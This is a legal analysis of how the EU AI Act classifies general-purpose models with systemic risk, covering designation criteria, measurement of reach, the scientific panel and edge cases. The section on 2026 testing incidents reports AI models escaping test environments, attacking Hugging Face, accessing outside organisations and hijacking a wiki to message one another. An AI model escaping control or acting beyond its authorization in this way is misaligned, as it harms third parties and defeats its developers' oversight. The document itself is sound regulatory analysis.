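A provider should be able to challenge a rejection before the General Court, because it is a formal decision with legal effects. Its options are more limited if the decision was right at the time but the model has since fallen behind. Article 52(5) lets a provider request a reassessment after six months, but only if the Commission designated the model under Article 52(4). The Act has no equivalent for a model that entered the tier by law. This is a strange omission, since such a model's status depends on a comparison with other models that keep improving. Under the DSA,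 by contrast, a platform loses its status after a year below the user threshold.

No provider is publicly known to have contested the presumption. An attempt could have stayed confidential, because the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection, but doesn't require it to publish the arguments it has received. Most attempts to rebut the DMA's gatekeeper presumption have succeeded, but they are a weak guide to how a challenge under the Act would fare because they concerned a company's market position rather than a model's capabilities.

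Commercial considerations may explain the lack of known cases. A provider would have to tell the Commission that its model is well behind the best models while telling customers that it competes with them. A company that already has a larger model in the systemic-risk tier would also gain less from a successful challenge, because it can apply some of the same safety measures to both models. The procedure should appeal most to a smaller developer with a single model just above 10^25 FLOP. The Act describes success as exceptional, but the largest training runs now use hundreds of times the threshold amount of compute, so many such developers should have a strong case.

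### Must a model also pose a systemic risk?

Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities alone don't put a model in the upper tier. They rely on the purpose of the rules and on the separate definition of systemic risk, which would have little function if capability were enough. They admit that Article 51(1) seems at first glance to make capability sufficient, because it puts a model in the upper tier if it meets "any" of the listed conditions.

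The plain reading, that high-impact capabilities are enough for classification, is more convincing than the view that systemic risk is a separate condition. Article 52(2) gives that view some support. By letting a provider show that a highly capable model presents no systemic risk, it implies that a model can have such capabilities without presenting the risk. But it also puts the burden of proof on the provider. If systemic risk were a separate condition, the Commission would have to establish it in each case. Recital 111 also supports the plain reading. It states that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, so a model "should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities".

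The disagreement matters most for a highly capable model with excellent safeguards, which Hacker and colleagues would leave out of the tier. The European Commission says in its guidelines that such a model still poses systemic risks, which its provider must keep assessing and reducing. The safeguards can count towards meeting the provider's duties but don't exempt it from them.

The Commission has the stronger argument here. If good safeguards took a model out of the tier, its provider would no longer have a duty under Article 55 to maintain them. Someone who stole the model or downloaded its published weights could also remove effective safeguards. But the Commission's position leaves few ways to win the second argument in Article 52(2). The guidelines give no example of a model that has high-impact capabilities but presents no systemic risk.

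Hacker and colleagues would prefer to change the law to define systemic risk separately from the group of models with extra duties. Lawmakers could then use compute, benchmark results, release date or company size to limit which models have those duties, and present this openly as a choice about costs and enforcement. This would be clearer than the current Act, which implies that a less advanced model can't create a systemic risk.

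## Designation by Commission decision: reach and the Annex XIII criteria

Under Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act, the Commission can also place a model in the upper tier if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models that qualify by law. It can make this designation on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

The word "impact" suggests that the Commission could designate a model that is much less capable than the leading models but has millions of users, but other parts of the Act make this harder.

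### The seven criteria

The Commission must consider seven criteria when deciding whether a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The table follows the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*.

| Criterion | What it measures | Figure in Annex XIII |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | The size of the model | None |
| (b) Training data | Quality or amount, for example in tokens | None |
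| (c) Training compute | FLOP, or a combination of other variables such as cost, time and energy | None |
| (d) Inputs and outputs | The types of data the model handles, and how advanced it is for each type | None |
| (e) Capabilities | Benchmark results, tasks it can do without extra training, ability to learn new ones, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | None |
| (f) Reach | Impact on the EU market | 10,000 registered business users |
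| (g) End-users | The number of registered end-users | None |

Criteria (a) to (c) largely overlap, because for a dense model any two of parameter count, dataset size and training compute give a good estimate of the third. Criterion (b) also covers data quality, which adds new information, but the Annex doesn't explain how to measure it.

Criterion (d) lets the Commission compare a model with others of the same kind, so an image generator could count as advanced even if it can't generate text. The criterion refers to "state of the art thresholds" for each type of data but doesn't set any. It also mentions biological sequences, which makes it relevant to specialised models.

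The broadest criterion is (e), which includes a model's autonomy and the tools it can use. In an answer about AI agents, the European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" for designation. A fairly small model that can operate other software for hours could therefore be a stronger candidate than a larger one that only answers questions.

Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment", but the Annex gives the criteria no weights and doesn't specify how many of them must point towards systemic risk. This gives the Commission room to deal with unusual models. It also means that a developer can't work out in advance whether the Commission will designate its model, though it can work out whether the model meets the compute threshold.

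The European Commission can specify and update the Annex XIII criteria by delegated act. There was no sign of such an act by early December 2026, and the Commission gave this work lower priority that year than its review of the compute threshold.

### What 10,000 business users prove

The DMA's gatekeeper test also uses the figure of 10,000 business users, but the figure has a weaker effect in Annex XIII. A company that meets all the DMA's thresholds is presumed to be a gatekeeper. A model with 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to meet only one of Annex XIII's seven criteria, high impact on the market because of its reach, and the Commission must still consider the other six.

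A model could reach this figure of 10,000 without much use, because the Annex counts the businesses to which the model has been "made available". Suppose a cloud company with 50,000 registered business customers in the EU adds a new model to its catalogue, and 200 of them try it. On a literal reading, the model passes 10,000 on its first day.

Counting only registered users can understate the reach of open models. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download may have no registered users, even if thousands of companies run copies. People who use a chatbot without an account aren't counted either. The Commission can't rely on the presumption in these cases, but it can still consider such use because the Annex doesn't limit reach to registered businesses.

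### Counting the people who use a model

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes a more precise measure. It defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model by giving it an input and getting a response. This includes people who type a question into a chatbot, but not those who read an AI-written article or have their email sorted by an AI spam filter.

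This is narrower than the DSA's approach, which counts people who only see content on a platform. The researchers rejected exposure as a measure because almost every internet user comes across the major models' output, so it wouldn't help tell those models apart.

People can use a model through an app or website, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The study proposes separate measures:

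- for apps with accounts, the number of registered users who send the model more than a set number of requests in a given period, such as a month;
- for apps without accounts, the number of internet addresses that do so;
- for APIs, the number of customers who do so.

Internet addresses are less reliable than accounts for counting users. One person may use several addresses, and people in the same office or household often share one, so the count can be too high or too low.

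The API figure can be far too low, because a single customer may be a software company whose app has a million users, all using the model through that one account. The researchers therefore want that company to report how many users it has, so that the regulator can add that number to the total. The table shows how this would work for an imaginary model in one month.

| Where people use the model | Users reported |
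|---|---|
| Developer's own app, with an account | 1,800,000 |
| Developer's own app, without an account | 400,000 |
| Developer's API | 12,000 |
| Another company's writing app, built on that API | 900,000 |
| A cloud company's API | 3,000 |
| Total | 3,115,000 |

Without the report from the writing app, the total would be about 2.2 million. Including the report counts some people twice. If a third of the writing app's users also have an account on the developer's app, the true number is about 2.8 million. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect. That seems right for the API customers who run apps, since each adds only one extra user, but counting the same person in several apps that use the model could push a model near a threshold over it.

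### Why downloads and surveys don't work

Röttger and colleagues reject all measures based on public information, such as download counts and searches for a model's name, although these would be easier to use. Such measures can't show how many people in the EU use a model in a particular month, or when that number falls. Downloads can understate use, since a company may download a model once and offer it to a million customers. They can also overstate it, since a thousand hobbyists may download a model and never open it. Closed models have no downloads to count, and companies could easily inflate measures such as mentions on social media.

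The AI Act classifies models rather than apps, and surveys can't easily measure a model's reach because few ChatGPT users know which model or version answers their questions. A regulator would also have to survey a large sample in every member state, perhaps each month. User figures published under the DSA, such as OpenAI's total for ChatGPT's search features, don't show how many people used any one model either.

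The study concludes that the companies offering the models have to supply the figures. Each month, every company above a reporting threshold would send the regulator a file with one line for each model, and the regulator would add up the figures. The researchers expect a reporting threshold in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies. Reach would count towards systemic risk only at a much higher level, probably millions of users. The researchers suggest collecting reports for several months before fixing either threshold, because nobody knows how many people in the EU use each model.

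The Commission may not have the power to require these reports, and the study does not settle whether it does. Many of the companies would only host another developer's model or build an app on it, while the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models applies mainly to the models' providers. The Commission can ask a provider for information, but the developer of an open model may not know who is running it. The proposal would therefore be easier to apply to closed models, although the researchers wanted it to cover open ones equally.

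Another difficulty is that the study would count each version of a model separately, such as a dated release of GPT-4o. The Commission's guidelines treat a provider's later training of a model as part of the same model, so the Commission would need to combine some versions. Otherwise, a company could keep the count for each version low by releasing an update every few weeks.

### How small biases could add up

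Röttger and colleagues are concerned with risks that exist only because many people use the same model. A chatbot influences what information its users see and how that information is presented. A slant in one conversation may have little effect on what a person believes, but the same slant across millions of conversations could affect society.

If a model tends to argue against a certain policy and this changes the mind of one user in 200, it would change 50 minds among 10,000 users and 100,000 among 20 million, which could be enough to decide a close vote. The study's own examples include models that argue against AI regulation whenever asked about it, repeat gender stereotypes in stories, favour American cultural norms, or give misleading answers about climate change.

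These risks don't require an advanced model. The researchers consider the risks from reach less severe than the catastrophe that the most capable models might one day help cause, the probability of which is disputed. But they think the risks from reach are "almost certainly" already present, because they come from ordinary use rather than deliberate misuse.

The argument is plausible, but the study doesn't measure how much any model has changed people's views. The effect might be smaller than the study suggests if users also read the news, talk to friends or use several models with different biases, or larger if they trust a chatbot more than other sources. The Commission would need evidence of how much a particular model changes people's views before it could show that the model's bias has a significant impact on the EU.

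The study also leaves out the effects of widespread AI use in general, such as job losses, because the Act regulates individual models. And it leaves out models used in critical places such as hospitals, banks and power networks, where use by a few customers could create a large risk.

### Can the Commission designate a popular but ordinary model?

Recital 111 suggests that the Commission could designate a model with 8 billion parameters and 30 million EU users even if its capabilities were years behind those of the leading models. The recital lists "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII also refers to "capabilities or an impact", and two of its seven criteria are based on user numbers.

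The European Commission has described the tier in similar terms. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that systemic risks can come from the most advanced models or from others with "an equivalent impact". A later Commission page refers to the "most advanced or most impactful" models.

Article 3(65) supports the opposite reading, because it limits systemic risk to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models and does not make reach an alternative to capability. The definition also applies to designation, because Article 52(4) allows the Commission to designate a model "as presenting systemic risks". If the recital and the definition conflict, the definition should prevail because it is in an article.

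The drafting of Annex XIII adds to the confusion. It requires an impact equivalent to "those set out in Article 51(1), point (a)", but point (a) mentions only capabilities. The most natural reading is that the impact must match that of a model with high-impact capabilities, though the Annex does not indicate how large that impact is.

The texts can be reconciled if the definition describes a type of risk that arises from the most advanced capabilities, without requiring every designated model to have them. Large-scale manipulation could be an example. A leading model may be more persuasive in each conversation, but a weaker one with far more users could do as much harm in total. This reading gives the word "impact" a purpose, and EU courts generally try to avoid interpretations that leave part of a law without effect.

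Many of the biases in the study would probably not qualify, even on Hacker and colleagues' fairly broad reading of "specific". A weak model can repeat gender stereotypes as easily as a strong one, so this risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities. Political persuasion is a closer case, because more capable models may be better at it.

The Commission would therefore have a weak legal case if it designated a model only because many people use it. Its case would be stronger if the model was also fairly close in capability to the leading models and the Commission could identify a risk that increases with capability. Reach would then help to show that the model's impact is equivalent. This is consistent with Recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with both capabilities and reach.

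Designation might also do little about bias. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks depends on the same definition, so a provider could argue that ordinary bias falls outside it. Röttger and colleagues examined the third draft of the Code of Practice, which treated risks to democracy and non-discrimination as secondary. They concluded that most of its commitments were general enough to cover bias, but that some, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, mainly addressed dangerous capabilities.

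They also list political and practical drawbacks. Using reach as a criterion could bring more providers under the rules, draw attention away from the most capable models and make the rules more controversial in countries that see bias as a political matter. The AI Office would need experts on social effects as well as on security.

The DSA already covers some of the same risks when a single app is large enough for designation, as ChatGPT is. Reach is therefore most useful in practice under the AI Act for a model that people use through hundreds of smaller apps. Each app might fall well short of the DSA's threshold of 45 million users, while the model could have more than that in total.

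### The scientific panel and its alerts

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative, but a scientific panel of independent experts can also formally prompt it to do so. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, ten months after the duties for general-purpose models began (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). They serve renewable two-year terms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include Yoshua Bengio.

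*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members of the scientific panel from working for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also publish declarations of interest. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one of those countries.

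Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for the upper tier. The alert must identify a contact at the provider and explain the facts and the panel's reasons.

Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about a concrete risk as a basis for designation. This looks like a drafting oversight, but it should make little difference because the Commission can still designate a model on its own initiative after receiving the other kind of alert.

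An alert needs the support of a majority of the panel's members, which is 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers to request information, evaluate the model or ask for changes. If it decides not to, it must close the alert. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the European Commission regulation allows the office to ask the panel for more information first. The two-week limit doesn't apply to designation, and Article 52 sets no deadline for it.

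The panel may struggle to gather evidence. Members can prepare an alert at any time, but the Commission pays them only for tasks the AI Office has requested. A request for a provider's internal documents needs the support of a third of the members, and the AI Office can refuse it. An alert about a secretive provider may therefore have to rely on public tests, leaks or the experts' own experiments.

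According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which models escaped control, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself. The panel isn't publicly known to have issued an alert, but it could have done so without the public knowing, because alerts are not among the documents its secretariat must publish.

Designation matters partly because the other route depends on providers being honest. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter to EU leaders from groups including The Future Society and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories warn that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and call for the EU to check providers' claims about compute and test results.

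### Asking for a reassessment

A provider can ask for a reassessment six months or more after its model is designated under Article 52(4). The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision. The Commission must consider the request but doesn't have to reassess the model. If it does and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

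For example, a provider whose model the Commission designates on 1 February 2027 could first request a reassessment on 1 August 2027. If the Commission confirmed the designation on 1 November, the provider could not ask again until 1 May 2028. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

This timetable suits capabilities better than reach. A model seldom loses its abilities, though rivals may overtake it, whereas its users can leave within weeks when a newer model comes out. Röttger and colleagues think a status based on reach would need regular reassessment, perhaps every month. Under the current rules, a model could lose nearly all its users soon after designation, and its provider could still have the extra duties for at least half a year.

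The right to ask for a reassessment doesn't expressly cover models that the Commission designates under Article 52(1) because their providers failed to report them, just as it doesn't cover models that entered the tier by law. That may be deliberate, since the providers should have notified the Commission.

### The public list of models

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, but sets no date for the first version. There was no sign of an official list by early December 2026, and the Commission hadn't announced that it had designated any model by decision. Some unofficial websites describe a list from May 2026, but the Commission's pages on the AI Act don't confirm that it exists.

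When enforcement began in August 2026, the European Commission announced tools for complaints and whistleblowers but did not mention a list of models with systemic risk. The Commission may already know from early notifications about models it can't name without revealing a company's plans. That could justify leaving out unreleased models, but it is a weak reason for not listing those already released.

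Because there is no public list of upper-tier models, a company that wants to retrain a model on a large scale has to ask the original developer whether the model is in that tier, or estimate the training compute itself. Researchers also can't tell whether a capable model is missing from the tier because its provider didn't report it, because the Commission accepted the provider's arguments, or because nobody has examined it.

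## Highly capable models with few users

A company with a very capable model and few users can be subject to the AI Act's upper-tier duties but is unlikely to be subject to the heaviest duties under either platform law.

The DSA has no capability test, so a service with too few users stays out of its top tier however capable its model is. Designation under the DMA depends on a company's position between businesses and their customers. The Commission can designate a service that misses the user thresholds, as it did with AWS and Azure, but only if it is a core platform service, which an AI model is not.

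Under the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it meets any one of the conditions in Article 51. None of these conditions is a user count in the text the European Commission has published since the July 2026 amendments. The number of users matters only when the Commission designates a model by decision, and even then the Commission can rely on capability instead.

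### A start-up above the compute threshold

Suppose a start-up with 60 employees trains a language model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and sells access to 12 companies in the EU. Based on Erben and colleagues' estimate, the training would cost about $21 million, which a well-funded start-up can raise. The model is above the compute threshold, so the start-up must notify the Commission and has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 as OpenAI. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there before it releases the model.

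A start-up with only 12 customers can try to show that its model is well behind the leading models, but its small customer base is a weak argument against systemic risk, because a model can pose such a risk without wide reach. The start-up could also gain millions of indirect users by signing one contract with a popular app.

If that app is a platform or search engine with more than 45 million users, its owner, not the start-up, has the DSA's top-tier duties. But under Article 53 of the AI Act, the start-up must give the owner technical information about the model, which the owner will need for its risk assessment.

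The Code of Practice lets small companies comply in simpler ways, such as through exemptions from some reporting, and ask the AI Office for support. They still have to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and keep it secure. This relief covers companies that meet the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise, and some slightly larger ones. To meet the definition, a company must have fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. An AI company with 100 staff and little revenue can therefore qualify even if it has a billion euros' worth of chips, unless a larger company owns too much of it.

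The AI Act gives small companies less protection from large fines when they provide general-purpose models. For most breaches of the Act, Article 99 caps a small company's fine at a fixed sum or a percentage of its turnover, whichever is lower. Article 101, which covers general-purpose models, has no such rule. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could therefore be fined up to €600,000 for breaking the rules on high-risk AI systems, but up to €15 million, 25 times as much, for breaking the rules on models. The Commission must keep any fine proportionate, so it would be unlikely to demand three-quarters of the company's turnover.

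### An efficient model below the threshold

A developer might need only 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that performs almost as well as the leading models, for example by distilling a larger one. The developer would have the basic duties that apply to providers of general-purpose models, but the model wouldn't be presumed to pose systemic risk, because that presumption applies only above 10^25 FLOP.

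A model slightly less capable than the most advanced ones doesn't have high-impact capabilities. If a model matches them, a literal reading of Article 51 puts it in the upper tier, but the duties of that tier are unlikely to have any effect until the Commission designates the model.

A model with few customers can still be designated, but it is harder to find. Researchers and journalists test popular models within days of release, whereas a developer that sells to three banks may publish no test results and may give outsiders no way to try its model. The AI Office can demand information from the developer, but only if it has some reason to look.

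### ESM3, a specialised model for designing proteins

Some dangerous abilities may appear first in models that only specialists use. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine ESM3, a protein model from the American company EvolutionaryScale. Given part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, ESM3 predicts the rest. This can help scientists design vaccines, but it might also help someone design a more dangerous pathogen. Qureshi and colleagues want ESM3's provider to have the upper tier's duties, but conclude that the Act doesn't currently impose them.

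One analysis divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and concludes that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon. Small improvements at several steps can add up. If an attacker had a 50% chance of completing each step, the chance of completing all seven would be 0.8%. Raising the chance to 60% for four steps would about double the total, to 1.6%.

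Those percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and that their model simplifies obstacles such as obtaining materials and using a laboratory. They also cite Peppin and colleagues, who doubt that current biological tools add much to the real-world risk.

Even if the danger is real, ESM3 can enter the upper tier only if it is a general-purpose model. It easily meets part of the definition, because developers can build it into other software. Even its smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, above the one billion that Recital 98 treats as an indicator of generality. But a general-purpose model must also perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and ESM3 may not meet this requirement. It can generate new proteins, predict their structure and function, and find sequences that fold into a given shape, but all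 of these tasks concern proteins.

Qureshi and colleagues argue that breadth within biology could be enough to make a model general-purpose, because the Act doesn't define generality. Under the Commission's guidelines, ESM3 probably wouldn't qualify, because it produces none of the types of output in their test and resembles the models of physical systems that they exclude. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) explains.

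The Commission's view is more convincing. A weather model can forecast rain, wind and storms, so if breadth within one field were enough, many models that hardly anyone considers general-purpose would qualify. Qureshi and colleagues point out that Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output. But a language model can also handle them, so this doesn't show that a model that handles only biological sequences is general-purpose.

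The paper also seems to misstate the smallest version's training compute. It reports 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for training on 771 billion tokens, but the standard formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for a model of that size, less than a hundredth as much. The published figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and for which the formula gives 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This matters because the paper is mainly about the smallest version, which anyone can download and which probably falls below even the 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models. EvolutionaryScale offers the two larger versions only through an API with safety filters.

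If ESM3 were general-purpose, the Commission would still have to find its capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the leading models. It could point out that ESM3 was among the best models for protein design. EvolutionaryScale could reply that the comparison is with general-purpose models, and that ESM3 can't do most of what they can. It is unclear whether the Act allows the Commission to rely on a single skill.

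Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term remedy, preferably combined with new guidelines that recognise generality within a specialised field. The Commission could change the guidelines by itself, but a court could still find that the Act doesn't cover such models. Parliament and the Council could instead amend Article 51 to let the Commission designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. An amendment would be slower but legally safer, and would also settle the legal position of similar models such as AlphaFold and RFdiffusion.

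The paper also suggests using different laws, such as EU export controls, which don't currently list the weights of biological models. Export controls wouldn't stop misuse inside the EU, and none of these remedies could recall the copies of ESM3 that people have already downloaded.

### Open weights and uncounted users

Suppose a research company trains a language model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights for anyone to download. Each copy runs on someone else's computer, so the company can't tell whether it has 500 users or 5 million. The DSA doesn't apply to the model because a file isn't an online service, although a website that hosts it may be a platform. The model isn't a core platform service under the DMA either.

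Under the AI Act, the company doesn't need to know how many users it has, because it can calculate its training compute. The model is in the upper tier, where the open-source exemption doesn't apply, so the company must prepare the technical documentation and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. Article 2(12), in the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of the Act, separately exempts open-source AI systems, but not models.

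The open-source exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk because openness solves only some of the problems the rules address. If anyone can inspect a model's weights and architecture, the developer has less need to describe them to customers. Under Recital 104, however, this transparency isn't enough to justify exempting a model with systemic risk. Publishing the weights doesn't show whether the model can help someone make a weapon, and it lets users remove the developer's safeguards.

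The developer also can't withdraw a model once people have copied it. Recital 112 gives one reason for early notification as the difficulty of taking the necessary measures, which may be harder after an open release. Precautions are therefore most useful before publication, when the developer can still add safeguards, delay the release or keep the weights private.

Once the weights of an upper-tier model are public, the Code of Practice no longer requires the developer to protect them from theft. The developer must still track serious incidents, but it can't see how people use their copies, so it has to rely on reports from users, researchers and the press.

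Below the upper tier, many models that people call open source don't qualify for the exemption. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and those that require the largest companies to get separate permission.

### A model offered to a few selected customers

Most of a provider's duties depend on whether it has placed the model on the market, which the Act defines as first making it available on the EU market (reproduced in SpringLex, 2024). Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. There is no minimum number of customers, so a developer that supplies its model to a single bank in Frankfurt has placed it on the market. Supplying the model only to banks in New York, for use there, probably doesn't count as placing it on the EU market.

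Anthropic's Mythos models are the best-known example of a restricted release. Officials feared that people could use Mythos to find and exploit weaknesses in important computer systems, and Anthropic at first limited access to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing programme. In May 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once the AI Office's powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

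A different body, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, got access earlier. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. ENISA has since begun testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The article says it is unclear what this access involves or what would happen if the tests revealed a serious problem.

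None of this establishes how the AI Office treats restricted releases. Regnier's remark implies he expected the office's powers to cover Mythos, but he did not say whether Anthropic had placed the model on the EU market. ENISA joined by invitation and doesn't enforce the AI Act. No formal Commission position on the question was apparent by early December 2026.

The definition suggests that a restricted release usually counts if any selected organisation receives the model in the EU. Anthropic could argue that Project Glasswing's members were only helping it test Mythos before a wider release. That argument would be weak for any member that used Mythos to protect its own systems, because that member would be benefiting from the model in its ordinary business.

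### A model kept inside the company

If a company never offers its model to anyone else, it may not be a "provider", because the Act defines a provider of a general-purpose model as someone who places it on the market. Recital 97, in Mishcon de Reya's edition, partly addresses this problem by exempting a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

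A bank would normally be exempt if it used its own model only to summarise staff meetings, but not if it used the model to decide who gets a loan. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the duties apply to models used for internal processes that are essential to a service or affect people's rights in the EU.

Recital 97 then adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", but it excludes models that a company uses before release for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping. Article 3 contains a similar exclusion. Without these exclusions, the obligations would cover every model above the compute threshold, even one that was never released.

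These sentences are consistent if "always" removes the exemption for internal use of the most advanced models but keeps the research exclusion. A laboratory that only runs experiments on an unreleased model would then have no upper-tier duties. If it also used the model to write the software behind its public chatbot, it would be doing more than research, and the duties could apply.

The binding articles give this reading only limited support. The Act also applies when a finished AI system is "put into service", which includes a company's own use in the EU, but the definition of that term doesn't mention models. The Commission would therefore have to treat internal use as making a model available on the EU market, which is difficult if only the developer's staff in California use it.

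### The 2026 escapes from testing

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. In a statement quoted by DW, OpenAI said the models had used a lot of computing power looking for a way onto the internet to solve an evaluation problem. The models included the recently launched GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Anthropic then reported that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations.

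Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines this as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose. An escaped model acts in the real world, but the definition describes a planned experiment, so it fits poorly with an escape the developer didn't intend.

The Commission has looked for other ways to apply the Act. It told MLex (2026) in September that internal use, including testing of this kind, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks lawmakers would have to update the Act if the exemption turned out to cover models that escape.

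The Next Web reported on 17 October that the AI Office had sent both companies formal requests because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). A week earlier, Virkkunen had told the scientific panel that the first requests to leading developers included a question about whether their models ran in environments the models couldn't break out of.

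Constantin drew on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), in which an unnamed Commission official set out a narrower position than the one MLex had reported. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU.

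Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, disagrees. He told MLex that the Act can't leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

Scannell has the better argument about a model that no customer has received. Placing a model on the market involves supplying it commercially, and a company doesn't supply a model by losing control of it. The laboratory comparison is a good reason to regulate such incidents, but it doesn't change what placing on the market means.

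The Commission's case is stronger if a released model was involved. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol is available in Europe, so OpenAI must secure it and report serious incidents. The exemption covers only testing before release, so the case depends heavily on whether Sol was already on the EU market when the escape happened. The unreleased model could also come under the Act if OpenAI built it from the same pre-training run as a released one, because the Commission's guidelines treat later work on a model as part of that model.

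Another difficulty is that the incidents came before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that the Commission was already in talks with both companies by 31 July. The Commission may therefore need to find a breach that continued after 2 August, such as a risk assessment that remained inadequate.

A later incident avoids that problem if it began after that date. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. The company filed an incident report with the EU, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has explained which duty the report was meant to meet. The Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm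 to health, rights, property or the environment. Nobody has shown that the takeover caused measurable harm, so the report doesn't prove that OpenAI accepts the Act's authority over escapes.

Scannell also doubts that the AI Office could do much if the Act applied. He told MLex that the office can't restrict models on the European market and that fines are its strongest power. Article 93 does let the Commission request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, but Scannell is right that the penalty for refusing is a fine. Withdrawing a model from sale also wouldn't stop it from escaping during a test.

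On 4 December, Reuters relayed Bloomberg's report on the likely investigations, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026). Stanciuc writes that the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That theory fits Article 55's wording on development and would work best for a model the company has since released. The Commission could then examine whether the provider had assessed the risk of an escape, without claiming that the escape itself placed the model on the market.

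### The five cases under each law

The table assumes that the developer doesn't also run a large platform of its own.

| Case | DSA top tier | DMA gatekeeper | AI Act upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with few customers, above 10^25 FLOP | No, too few users | No, too small and no core platform service | Yes, with the full duties |
| Efficient model below 10^25 FLOP, close to the leaders | No, too few users | No core platform service | In practice, only if the Commission designates it |
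| ESM3 | No, not a platform or search engine | No core platform service | No, unless the Commission treats it as general-purpose and designates it |
| Open-weight model above 10^25 FLOP | No, though a site that hosts it may qualify | No core platform service | Yes, and the open-source exemption doesn't apply |
| Model above 10^25 FLOP with restricted or internal use | No, too few users or no public service | No core platform service | Yes if even one EU customer receives it; no if used only for research before release; disputed for other internal use and escapes |
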